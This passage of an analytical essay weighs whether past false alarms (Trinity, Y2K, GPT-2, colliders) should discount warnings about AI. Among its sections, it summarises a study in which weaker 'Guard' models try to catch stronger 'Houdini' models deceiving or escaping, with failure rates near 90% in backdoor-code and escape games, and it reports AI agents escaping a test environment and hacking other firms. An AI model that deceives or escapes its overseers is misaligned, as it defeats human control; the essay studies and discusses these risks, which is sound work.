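Texts about the dangers of AI change some opinions, but researchers have rarely isolated the effect of a historical comparison. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues asked 815 Americans for their views before and after reading articles. In the main experiment, 718 people read about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the versions described the systems in human terms, for example by saying that the models "think". The wording made little or no difference to opinions on almost every question, from who is responsible for harm to whether AI will replace doctors.

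The other 97 people read a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. This result was about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. Participants also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, so some of that change may come from the wording. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about humans losing control of AI. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the nuclear comparison from that of the rest of the packet.

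Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a control group and much larger samples. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either no headlines or five headlines about existential risk, immediate harms or benefits. In two of the experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, but was no longer statistically clear after a correction for the number of tests. These headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which they considered more likely than catastrophe throughout.

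A few experiments come closer to testing comparisons and images. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that Americans who read a text framing AI as a Pandora's box supported it less than those who read about social progress. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes a June 2018 survey in which most messages about an AI arms race did little to change people's preferences. One message, however, led to 27% less agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

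Stories about AI can raise concern even when they contain no history. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about identifiable individuals increased it more than stories about statistical victims. This may be one reason people like to tell the Trinity story through Fermi and his bet, though the experiment did not test historical stories.

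The comparisons people already use are harder to learn from. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from the American public over a year. People who thought of AI as a thief trusted it less and were less likely to use it, and the metaphors of a god and a brain also helped to predict people's attitudes. But these are correlations, and someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

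The evidence suggests that a text about danger can shift opinion modestly for a short time. But none of these experiments compared the popular version of a past scare with a more accurate one, so they do not show how much of the Trinity story's influence would remain after a correction.

### How far this applies to experts

Experts have some protection that laboratory participants lack, because they can look up the original documents, take weeks over an argument and answer their critics. They also know more, and in the experiments on Iran, Italy and Catalonia, analogies had less effect on people who knew more. But that knowledge was about a current situation, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a superintelligent AI would behave. Even specialists may therefore have to rely on comparisons more than in their ordinary work.

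Even experts can misjudge or misreport the past. Studies of foreign policy cited by Blair and colleagues found that officials often used the first comparison that came to mind without checking whether it fitted. Hindsight bias affects professional historians too. A researcher can also look up a number and still copy it wrongly, as seems to have happened with the exponents attached to the Compton figure.

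Researchers also use analogies for purposes the experiments do not measure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, found that many uses do not depend on the two being similar. A researcher might ask why a nuclear policy worked, discover that AI lacks the necessary conditions, and learn from the difference. A retold scare is more likely to mislead when a writer uses it as a short proof without discussing where the comparison fails.

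### How much trust does a false alarm cost?

People who have heard several false alarms sometimes take less notice of the next warning, but they usually lose less trust than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but an untreated road that froze cost much more. Participants had a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

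The 354 participants showed only a moderate cry-wolf effect. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms made their decisions worse, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Giving people the probability of freezing helped more. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reported that participants were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included this probability.

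Some research on tornadoes has found that people respond less, and suffer more casualties, in places with many false alarms, but other studies of tornadoes and hurricanes have found no clear effect. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that warnings about hazards with a high rate of false alarms become less effective over time, but that openness from the agencies responsible can reduce scepticism. In all these cases, people hear repeated warnings about the same kind of danger and soon find out whether each was right, so they can fairly easily learn how far to trust the source.

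## Do past false alarms make warnings about AI less credible?

Past false alarms make warnings about AI less credible, but much less than the people who cite them think. Warnings that a technology will end the world are much rarer than weather warnings, and they come from different people about different dangers. Even if ten such warnings had all proved false, a standard formula would still give the next one about an 8% chance of being right. That is close to the 10% forecast that the political scientist John Mueller offers as an example of alarmism.

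### What doubters infer from the record

The argument that past false alarms make warnings about AI less credible returned to the opinion pages in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Columnists replied that they had heard this before. Queen (2026) gave the column *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* a subtitle pointing out that people had expected the same of everything else.

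Mueller supports the argument with the longest history of false alarms. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of all life was near and "cannot be evaded", and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Later alarms were about Japan, China and terrorism. Mueller infers that alarm about AI is the latest example of a lasting habit. He does not estimate the danger from AI or discuss how it might arise, so his argument is about the people who give warnings.

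James Lewis goes further in the CSIS essay, saying the question is why people make warnings about AI, not whether the warnings are right, "since they are not". He suggests that nuclear weapons taught people to expect catastrophe from science, that Western countries have lost faith in their ability to manage change, and that frightening stories attract large audiences online. These explanations could account for a mistaken belief, but Lewis first has to show that the belief is mistaken, and his main evidence for that is the list of earlier panics.

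The psychologist Steven Pinker draws a more careful conclusion in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He describes Y2K as a panic and a reminder that people are prone to "techno-apocalyptic delusions", but grants that this does not make every warning a false alarm. He also argues that an intelligent machine need not want power, so his case about AI does not depend only on past false alarms.

The writers who called AI a new Y2K in 2026 drew different conclusions from the comparison. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, suspects that someone planned the September panic to win regulation, though he admits there is "no direct proof". That claim about motives would need its own evidence, whatever happened in 2000. Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, writes that the nation needs to modernise, "but safely". Pethokoukis (2026), in *Corporate America’s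 AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s*, describes companies as now copying the Y2K repairs to protect themselves against AI.

The best version of the doubters' argument combines several of these points. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts predictions that civilisation would collapse through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and AI is the latest subject of such predictions. They bring attention and sometimes money, so people would probably make them even if there were no danger. Anyone who hears a new one should therefore assume at first that it is unlikely to come true, and ask for good evidence.

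Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to a much weaker version of the argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He had read a thread in which someone argued that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander objected that one mistaken fear shows only that some fears are mistaken, which everybody already knew. He added that the fear of coffee wasn't foolish, because kings and queens had worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise revolutions in England and France.

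### Ten warnings and Laplace's rule

A longer list is better evidence than one example, and we can calculate how much better. Suppose someone lists ten past warnings of disaster, none of which came true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. If k of n past warnings were right, the chance that the next one is right is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible share of correct warnings, from none to all, as equally likely. It then gives more weight to the shares that fit the record. If half of all such warnings were right, ten false alarms in a row would happen only once in 1,024 times. If a tenth were right, it would happen about 35% of the time. Averaging over every possible share gives

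(0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/12 ≈ 8%

The median AI researcher in the survey that AI Impacts cited put the risk at 5–10%. Ten false alarms out of ten are therefore no reason to call that estimate alarmist.

The result also depends on how the doubter classifies each case, and many lists of false alarms include disasters that were averted. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people cite the ozone layer and Y2K as warnings that came to nothing. In the 1970s scientists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to a treaty to phase out those gases. Anyone who counts this as a false alarm is treating the treaty's success as evidence against the scientists who called for it.

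The table shows what happens to the imaginary list when someone corrects it. It assumes that three of the ten warnings concerned averted disasters.

| List | Warnings | Real dangers | Chance that the next warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten count as false alarms | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| The three averted disasters come off the list | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| One case, such as Y2K, counts as half real | 10 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
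| All three averted disasters count as real dangers | 10 | 3 | 33% |
| The list also gains two warnings that came true | 12 | 5 | 43% |
| All ten count as false alarms, and so do 88 more | 98 | 0 | 1% |

Leaving out the averted disasters barely changes the estimate, while counting them as real dangers quadruples it. The right choice depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether disaster will strike, given that people usually respond to warnings, can reasonably count an averted disaster as a case in which nothing happened. But someone deciding whether to respond needs to know what would happen if nobody did, and for that purpose the danger to the ozone layer counts as real.

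None of these percentages is a good estimate of the risk from AI. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance before any cases are counted, which is far too high a starting point for the end of the world. But a lower starting point does not make the list of false alarms stronger evidence. Suppose a doubter starts at 1 in 1,000, as firmly as if they had seen 1,000 warnings of which one was right. Ten more false alarms lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,010, so almost all of this doubter's confidence comes from something other than those ten cases.

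### If people would give the warning anyway

Another reader of Alexander's blog made a stronger argument by comparing warnings with the complaint that young people are getting worse. If older people in every generation make this complaint, whatever the young are like, it is no evidence about the young. Likewise, if people predict doom from every important technology, a prediction of doom from AI is no evidence about AI.

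A record of false alarms is a good reason to ignore a warning, but not a reason to think the technology is safe. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new technologies are dangerous, and that people warn about all 5 and 45 of the harmless ones. Then 5 of 50 warnings are right, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 5% to 10%. If people instead warn about all 100, 95 of the warnings are false alarms, and a warning doesn't change the chance of danger. The next technology still has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same as if nobody had warned about it.

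False alarms could bring the chance below 5% only if people warned less often about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones. One reader suggested something like this, arguing that a prediction of doom from AI should be reassuring because predictions usually fail and the biggest events usually come as a surprise. This would mean AI becomes safer each time another expert starts to worry about it, which is hard to believe.

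### Which past cases resemble AI?

In late 2024 Sarah Guo, who runs a venture capital firm, told a New York Times conference that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". People did fear both, but there is little sign that anyone thought either would kill everybody. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains might injure the brain and drive passengers mad, which was a false alarm. Overhead electric wires were a real danger, and New Yorkers objected to them after a series of fatal accidents, including that of John Feeks, a lineman who was electrocuted above a Manhattan street in 1889.

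A doubter can make a long list of false alarms by including fears like these, but the cases have little in common with losing control of a highly capable machine. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), an essay about jobs, shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Higgins notes that most people worked on farms a century and a half ago, and that machines took over most of that work without causing widespread unemployment. This precedent concerns how economies adapt, so it is relevant to whether workers will find new jobs, but it has almost no bearing on extinction. Lewis nevertheless moves from one subject to the other within a single essay.

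Alexander found that the lists of past false alarms don't fit any clear rule. Overpopulation and global cooling are not technologies, so they don't belong under the rule that most technologies turn out well. They don't fit the rule that the world never ends either, because those warnings predicted many deaths rather than human extinction.

The cases most like AI are those in which specialists seriously asked whether a new technology might destroy humanity, but there are very few of them. Physicists asked it about the first atomic bomb and about particle colliders, and in both cases they could calculate an answer. Nuclear war is a third case, which Lewis accepts as a real danger. With one real danger in three cases, Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance that the next case will be real. Without nuclear war, it gives 25%. The list is too short to support any estimate if one case can change the answer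 that much. A doubter therefore has to choose between many cases that hardly resemble AI and a few that do.

### Warnings missing from the lists

People who compile lists of false alarms usually set out to find them. According to Alexander, the fear of coffee would be very slight evidence that fears are usually mistaken if someone happened to pick it in an unbiased survey of past fears, but it is almost no evidence if the person chose it because it supports the argument.

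Alexander answers with his own list of dangers that people took too lightly until they had done great harm, including tobacco, lead in petrol and the opioid OxyContin. A danger counts in favour of warnings only if someone warned about it, which is true of only some of his examples. In 1925, for example, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned American health officials that leaded petrol could poison the public, as it did over the decades that companies went on selling it.

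Alexander admits he can't say whether groundless panics or neglected dangers are more common. He thinks working this out is somewhere between something "nobody has done" and something impossible in principle. He also found that he had once accepted an argument of the same kind from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But one expert's mistake about nuclear energy does not show that superintelligent AI is possible.

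The total also depends on how strictly someone judges each forecast. Mueller counts the warning about the next European war as a failure, and European civilisation did survive. But that war came and killed tens of millions of people, so the warning was badly exaggerated rather than baseless. Lewis is similarly strict about the pandemic forecast of 2019.

Many of the forecasters Mueller quotes were certain, and a single failure proves such a forecast wrong. A forecast of a 10% chance of disaster is much harder to test. If ten independent dangers each carried that chance, there would be a 35% chance that none ended in disaster. It would take 29 such forecasts without a disaster for the record to be surprising by the usual statistical standard of one in twenty. This supports Mueller's complaint that such forecasts are hard to refute, but a low probability may also be an honest estimate.

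### When nobody would be left to count

No list of past warnings can include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this problem, known as observer selection, in the debate about colliders. If 1,024 planets each faced ten dangers in turn, with a 50% chance of extinction each time, an average of one planet would survive all ten. Its historians would know of ten extinction warnings that had not come true. Using Laplace's rule, they would put the chance of extinction from the next danger at 8%, when it is actually 50%.

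Doubters can fairly reply that most of the cases they cite, such as the famines predicted in the 1960s, would have left survivors, so the failure of those forecasts is real evidence that people exaggerate dangers. But these are also the cases that least resemble extinction by AI.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Some readers of Alexander's blog took the argument to be that experts have often been wrong and so deserve less trust. Another reader replied that many panics start with important people who know little about the subject. That explanation doesn't work for AI, because the people warning about it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field.

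The earlier scares suggest that expert support is a good reason to investigate a fear but can't settle whether the fear is correct. Leading biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, and for ordinary experiments it was very probably false. Physicists raised the fear that the atmosphere could burn, then showed that it could not. By the time the Large Hadron Collider started, people worried about it could read a detailed safety review that most physicists accepted. People worried about AI have no such review, because the researchers themselves disagree.

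*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. The wrong predictions matter if they all err in the same direction, because people who have always expected too much from AI would probably also expect it to become dangerous too soon. But some experts have expected too little. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did.

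Ball's second point, about working in the industry, is related to an old rule of thumb that another reader proposed. Under this rule, most threats come to nothing if the person describing them stands to gain from being believed. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, applies the same suspicion to AI companies. He writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill everyone, because scare stories help bring in investment.

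The rule is useful, but it works less well when both sides have money at stake. AI companies also gain if customers and governments believe their products are safe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, complains that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public there is nothing to fear. A warning can also be self-interested and still partly true. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against his competitors' alternating current and arranged for it to kill animals in public. Alternating current could indeed kill, but it won, and billions of people now use it.

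Coxon's case is a useful test because columnists argued about his motives as well as his claims. Marcus rejects his forecast but defends him against false stories about his career and calls for nuance. After about three years inside two leading companies, Coxon could report what their employees were thinking, but he was in no better position than other specialists to know whether humanity would survive until 2031. On this view, someone can be a good witness on one subject while speculating on another, so it makes little sense to accept or reject everything he says.

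### How OpenAI held back GPT-2

One scare that people now retell is about AI itself, and it concerns GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, in February 2019. It released a small version but withheld the largest, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It worried that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It did not warn in the announcement that GPT-2 might escape human control or threaten humanity.

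In 2019, newspapers reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 model might be "too dangerous to release", and people remember that phrase. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics now argue that OpenAI called a harmless program dangerous, so nobody should believe what AI companies say about more recent systems.

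The critics are right that GPT-2 did little visible harm. Some evidence also suggests that the delay made little difference. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of fake news followed. Readers in one study also found the largest model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the next largest. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm, though a mild and tentative one.

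OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect. Since 2024 it has published reports about people who used its later models for scams and covert political propaganda. Its warning also belongs in a different reference class from warnings of extinction. A company that overestimated how soon a program would be useful to spammers may also overestimate other dangers, so the case counts slightly against its judgement. But the popular version of the story is persuasive mostly because it replaces a worry about spam with a worry about the end of the world.

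Other claims that AI researchers have raised false alarms also tend to rest on few failed predictions. The best-known open letter of 2023 called for a six-month pause, and the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot fail until 2043.

Critics have a better case when they point to proposed rules. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, suggested strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, including a promise to withdraw any model that its developer could not prove trustworthy. Companies had already released more powerful models without disaster. Proposing a precaution is different from predicting a catastrophe, but people who repeatedly set the threshold far too low will find it harder to persuade others later.

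### What the argument can still do

Past false alarms are a good reason to ask people who warn about AI to explain how the harm would come about, give a probability and a date where they can, and say what evidence would change their minds. False alarms are also a reason to be careful about expensive policies based on fear alone, since some of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Lewis worries that needless rules on AI would hold back economies and hurt poorer people most.

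The argument from past false alarms is much less useful for deciding which dangers are real, and the doubters don't use it for that. *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, which Strom published on the same day as his column about Y2K, warns about cyberattacks, economic damage and the use of AI to control information. If past panics were enough reason to dismiss warnings about AI, we would have to dismiss these too. Strom takes these dangers seriously because of what he thinks AI systems can do and who controls them. He is right to argue on those grounds, and people who fear extinction may do the same.

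Information about the case at hand usually outweighs a base rate. An engineer may know that only one bridge in a thousand of a certain design has failed, but will still close a bridge after finding a crack in its main beam. The same is true of reassuring evidence. Suppose someone starts with the 1 in 12 chance of danger from the list of ten false alarms, which is odds of 1 to 11. A safety test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. The odds fall to 1 to 110, a chance of just under 1%. Under Laplace's rule, it would take 99 more false alarms to lower the estimate that far. A result that was five times as likely if the system is dangerous would instead raise the chance to 31%.

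Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who was OpenAI's policy director when it held back GPT-2, uses a childhood memory to argue for direct evidence. He used to see creatures in his dark bedroom, but when he turned on the light they were only clothes on a chair. With AI, he argues, people have turned on the light and found that the creatures are real. Clark's company sells AI, and his story, like the tale about coffee, is not proof. But he is right that direct evidence is the way to settle whether the dangers are real.

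A "bot swarm" incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, occurred shortly before the September columns. Strom denies that an AI went rogue. He says the system did what it was told and the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, was defective. Investigators can check that explanation against the system's instructions and the records of what it did. Even if Strom is right, the incident is evidence that a developer's containment can fail, which matters whether or not the system had goals of its own.

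## Do the stories told by those who warn about AI support caution?

The stories do support caution about AI, but more weakly than the people who tell them suppose, and often for a different reason. Physicists did not knowingly risk destroying the world in 1945, so the Trinity test can't show that AI developers will. However, before using the bomb and two later colliders, physicists worked out why they would not destroy the world, and nobody can yet do the same for a superintelligent AI. Y2K shows that many organisations can repair a dangerous computer fault in time, although that fault was far easier to find and fix than anything people fear from AI.

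### Did physicists gamble with the world?

According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the "Pacing the Frontier" statement calls for the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. In a comment that akrolsmir copied, Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American laboratories could probably coordinate. But Zhao feared that rivalry with China would lead people to gamble as the Manhattan Project had, and that this time the result might be the "general disempowerment of humanity".

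Zhao wrote of igniting oxygen, but the physicists worried about nuclear fusion in nitrogen. The error suggests that Zhao was repeating the popular version of the story, though it does not weaken Zhao's argument.

A bigger problem is that the argument works only if the physicists still saw ignition as a serious possibility on the morning of the test and went ahead because of the war. By then, according to the laboratory's official history, they had calculated that hot air would lose energy faster than it gained it at any temperature. Since they had checked the danger and found it negligible, going ahead was not a gamble, and it doesn't show what they would have done if the calculation had come out the other way.

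The little evidence on that question points against Zhao. In Pearl Buck's article, Arthur Compton says it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If he meant it, he put humanity's survival ahead of winning the race. But he said so long after the war, when saying it had no consequences for him. The race with Germany can't explain the final decision either, because Germany had surrendered almost ten weeks before the test.

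It is nearly right to call Zhao's story false, but LA-602 is the wrong document to cite for this, because the physicists finished it only after the test. They had strong reasons before the test to think ignition extremely unlikely. The evidence about their work from that time is good, but it does not show that they knew the chance was zero.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) uses the same document to reach the opposite conclusion. He writes that three physicists studied the danger and ended their report by calling for further work, and that the project went ahead with the Trinity test "despite this remaining inconclusiveness". But the physicists wrote that call for further work more than a year after the test.

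Häggström compares that sentence with one in OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but added that fully describing these risks would take further research. Because OpenAI published this caveat when it released the model, GPT-4 is a better example than Trinity of people going ahead with an admitted gap in their knowledge. The caveat is still weak evidence of danger, because scientists call for further research in all kinds of papers.

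Zhao may well be right that competition makes people accept too much risk, and there is better evidence for this than Trinity. The Castle Bravo test took place during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Its designers had badly underestimated its yield, and its fallout reached inhabited islands. Other signatories of the statement, who work in AI, described similar pressures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI pushes laboratories to "cut corners on safety", and Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that competition seems to keep their work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Signatories are not a neutral sample, but these two can see the pressures directly.

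However, there is some evidence that a company in a race can stop, at least briefly, after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios.

### What a single case can contribute

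There was only one Manhattan Project, so nobody can say how often scientists in a race take reckless risks, or which features of the project led to its result. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, calls this the "n=1 problem". It finds that such a precedent can still legitimately be used to supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make people take bold proposals more seriously.

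Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and he infers that an AI company would not keep its main ideas secret for long either. A company that planned to leave safety work until just before it built a very powerful system might therefore have little time to do that work before rivals caught up. Although one leak can't show how often secrets escape, it does show that strict security can fail.

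Another warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux, another of the researchers reviewed, concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This matters for "Pacing the Frontier" because many of its signatories want an agreement that includes China. The plan also shows that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful technology, so a similarly ambitious proposal for AI is not necessarily absurd.

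Sometimes a comparison is useful because it shows how AI differs from an earlier technology. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Several researchers have therefore suggested controlling the advanced chips used to train AI, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them.

The researchers reviewed here mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. Stafford and colleagues instead model AI competition as a mixture of an arms race and a race for patents. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending more on safety can increase the risk if it encourages a company to release an immature system sooner. This is only a model, but it explains how a race could cause harm, which a story about Trinity does not.

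A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Trinity shows that scientists in a race can stop to check whether their work might destroy the world, which is almost the reverse of what Zhao used it to show.

### The Compton constant and the 90% figure

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The magazine adds that Tegmark himself put the likelihood of the danger at 90%. That figure has a basis, but it measures something narrower than that danger.

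It matches results in the study by Engels and colleagues, of whom Tegmark was one. They asked how well a weaker AI that people trust could supervise a stronger one that they don't. In a series of games, a "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini" that was trying to deceive it or escape. The researchers gave each model a rating in each game, using a formula from chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

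G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. If the two are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking, and fitted lines to the results. They used the lines to estimate how supervision would go if the Houdini's general ability were 400 points above the starting Guard's. They also allowed supervision to proceed in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

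Steps can help if the game favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard would be 400 points ahead of an equally able Houdini, but must supervise one that is 400 points more able. The two differences cancel out, so the Guard wins 50% of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each step and wins it 76% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. A third step would lower it to 56%, because it adds another chance to fail.

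The table gives the estimates for the four games, using the best number of steps in each.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
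| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing game | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The 90% failure rate applies to two of the four games. Supervision does much better in Debate, where it succeeds about half the time, but a judge guessing at random would do about as well.

None of these figures is the probability that humanity will lose control of AI. The researchers told every Houdini to deceive or escape, so the results apply only to systems that are trying to. If one superintelligent system in ten tried, a 90% failure rate would mean a 9% chance of escape for each system. The games are also far from real life. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and many of the hidden faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a human programmer. Engels and colleagues point out these limits. They do not present the 90% as an estimate of the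 Compton constant, but hope that more realistic tests will one day provide one.

The calculation about the atmosphere exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty, so its errors all went the same way, whereas those in the study of supervision could go either way. The study's 90% estimate is too high if a superintelligence would not try to escape, and too low if it would be much more than 400 points ahead of its Guard, so it is neither an upper bound nor a good best estimate. The fitted lines also describe a particular group of language models, and nobody knows whether the lines would continue as far as superintelligence.

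The demand for numbers doesn't depend on the story about Compton. Engels and colleagues also mention American limits of one fatality in 100,000 hours for aircraft and one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. These are better precedents because regulators actually use them. Engineers can check such figures against accident records and the failure rates of parts, but there are no such records for superintelligence. A company that had to publish a percentage could easily choose assumptions that produced a small one.

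The physicists of the Manhattan Project worked out what would have to happen for the air to burn and how far short of that a bomb would fall, which was more useful than calculating a percentage. An AI company could do something similar by listing the steps through which it might lose control of a system, then showing that the system could not complete at least one of them. OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4 probably could not copy itself was a rough version of this kind of argument, which, unlike the one about air, has to be made again for each more capable model.

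### How much risk is too much?

AI Impacts looked for scientists who had said what risk of extinction they would accept, and found that their limits were nearly always tiny.

| Who | Risk | What it applied to | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in 1 million | The Trinity test | Compton may never have set this limit |
| Dar and colleagues | 2 in 100 million | Ten years of the Brookhaven collider | They called this bound safe but did not say it was the most they would accept |
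| Kent | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 10²² counting future people | Any experiment that might kill everyone | Kent adapted it from limits on radiation |
| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | 2 in 100 | The development of AI as a whole | A personal view that depends on enormous benefits |

All of these are lower than the 5–10% chance of catastrophe that the median AI researcher gave in the survey AI Impacts cites, with or without the doubtful Compton figure. Even 5% is 2.5 million times the bound that Dar and colleagues called safe. However, this compares an upper bound from physics with a survey answer that could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. The comparison shows that AI researchers believe they are taking a risk that other scientists would have refused, but it doesn't show that the risk is that large.

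The benefits also differ. A patient may accept a dangerous operation to cure cancer but not to remove a mole. A collider offers only knowledge, while Aaronson argues that AI might help humanity escape other threats to its survival. Suppose those threats carry a 10% chance of extinction, and AI would halve that while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would fall to about 7%, so building AI would be the safer choice. But the added 2% equals 160 million expected deaths at today's population, and the argument works only if AI reduces the other dangers by more than it adds, which nobody has shown.

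Häggström makes his case for caution with an imaginary taxi ride. The driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. He thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint, because everyone's life is at stake, nobody knows the odds, and the companies have not asked the people they are putting at risk. But he acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes.

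He doesn't say exactly how much risk he would accept. He would not object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of global catastrophe, since crossing the street probably carries a greater risk of setting one off. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously, but he won't reject that risk on that basis alone because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses. He puts the actual risk from AI in the double-digit percentages. That is his own judgement, and he argues that developers should have to prove it wrong before they release a system.

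His best point is that risk accumulates with each release. Someone who accepts a 2% risk from one new model would presumably accept it from the next, and from every competitor's model too. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. Most releases so far have probably carried much less risk, but the reasoning shows that a limit on risk has to cover the whole series of models.

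Häggström wants voters to decide whether companies may proceed, in elections where AI is a central issue. He does not think companies need permission from every person on Earth, because a single refusal could then stop any large project. The accurate history of Trinity gives his view some support. A small group settled the question in secret on behalf of everyone alive, and although their answer was right, that did not entitle them to decide alone.

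None of these arguments depends on the misdated report. Without Trinity, Häggström would lose a striking comparison, but the arguments about the taxi, the repeated releases and consent would be just as strong.

### Could AI developers meet the collider standard?

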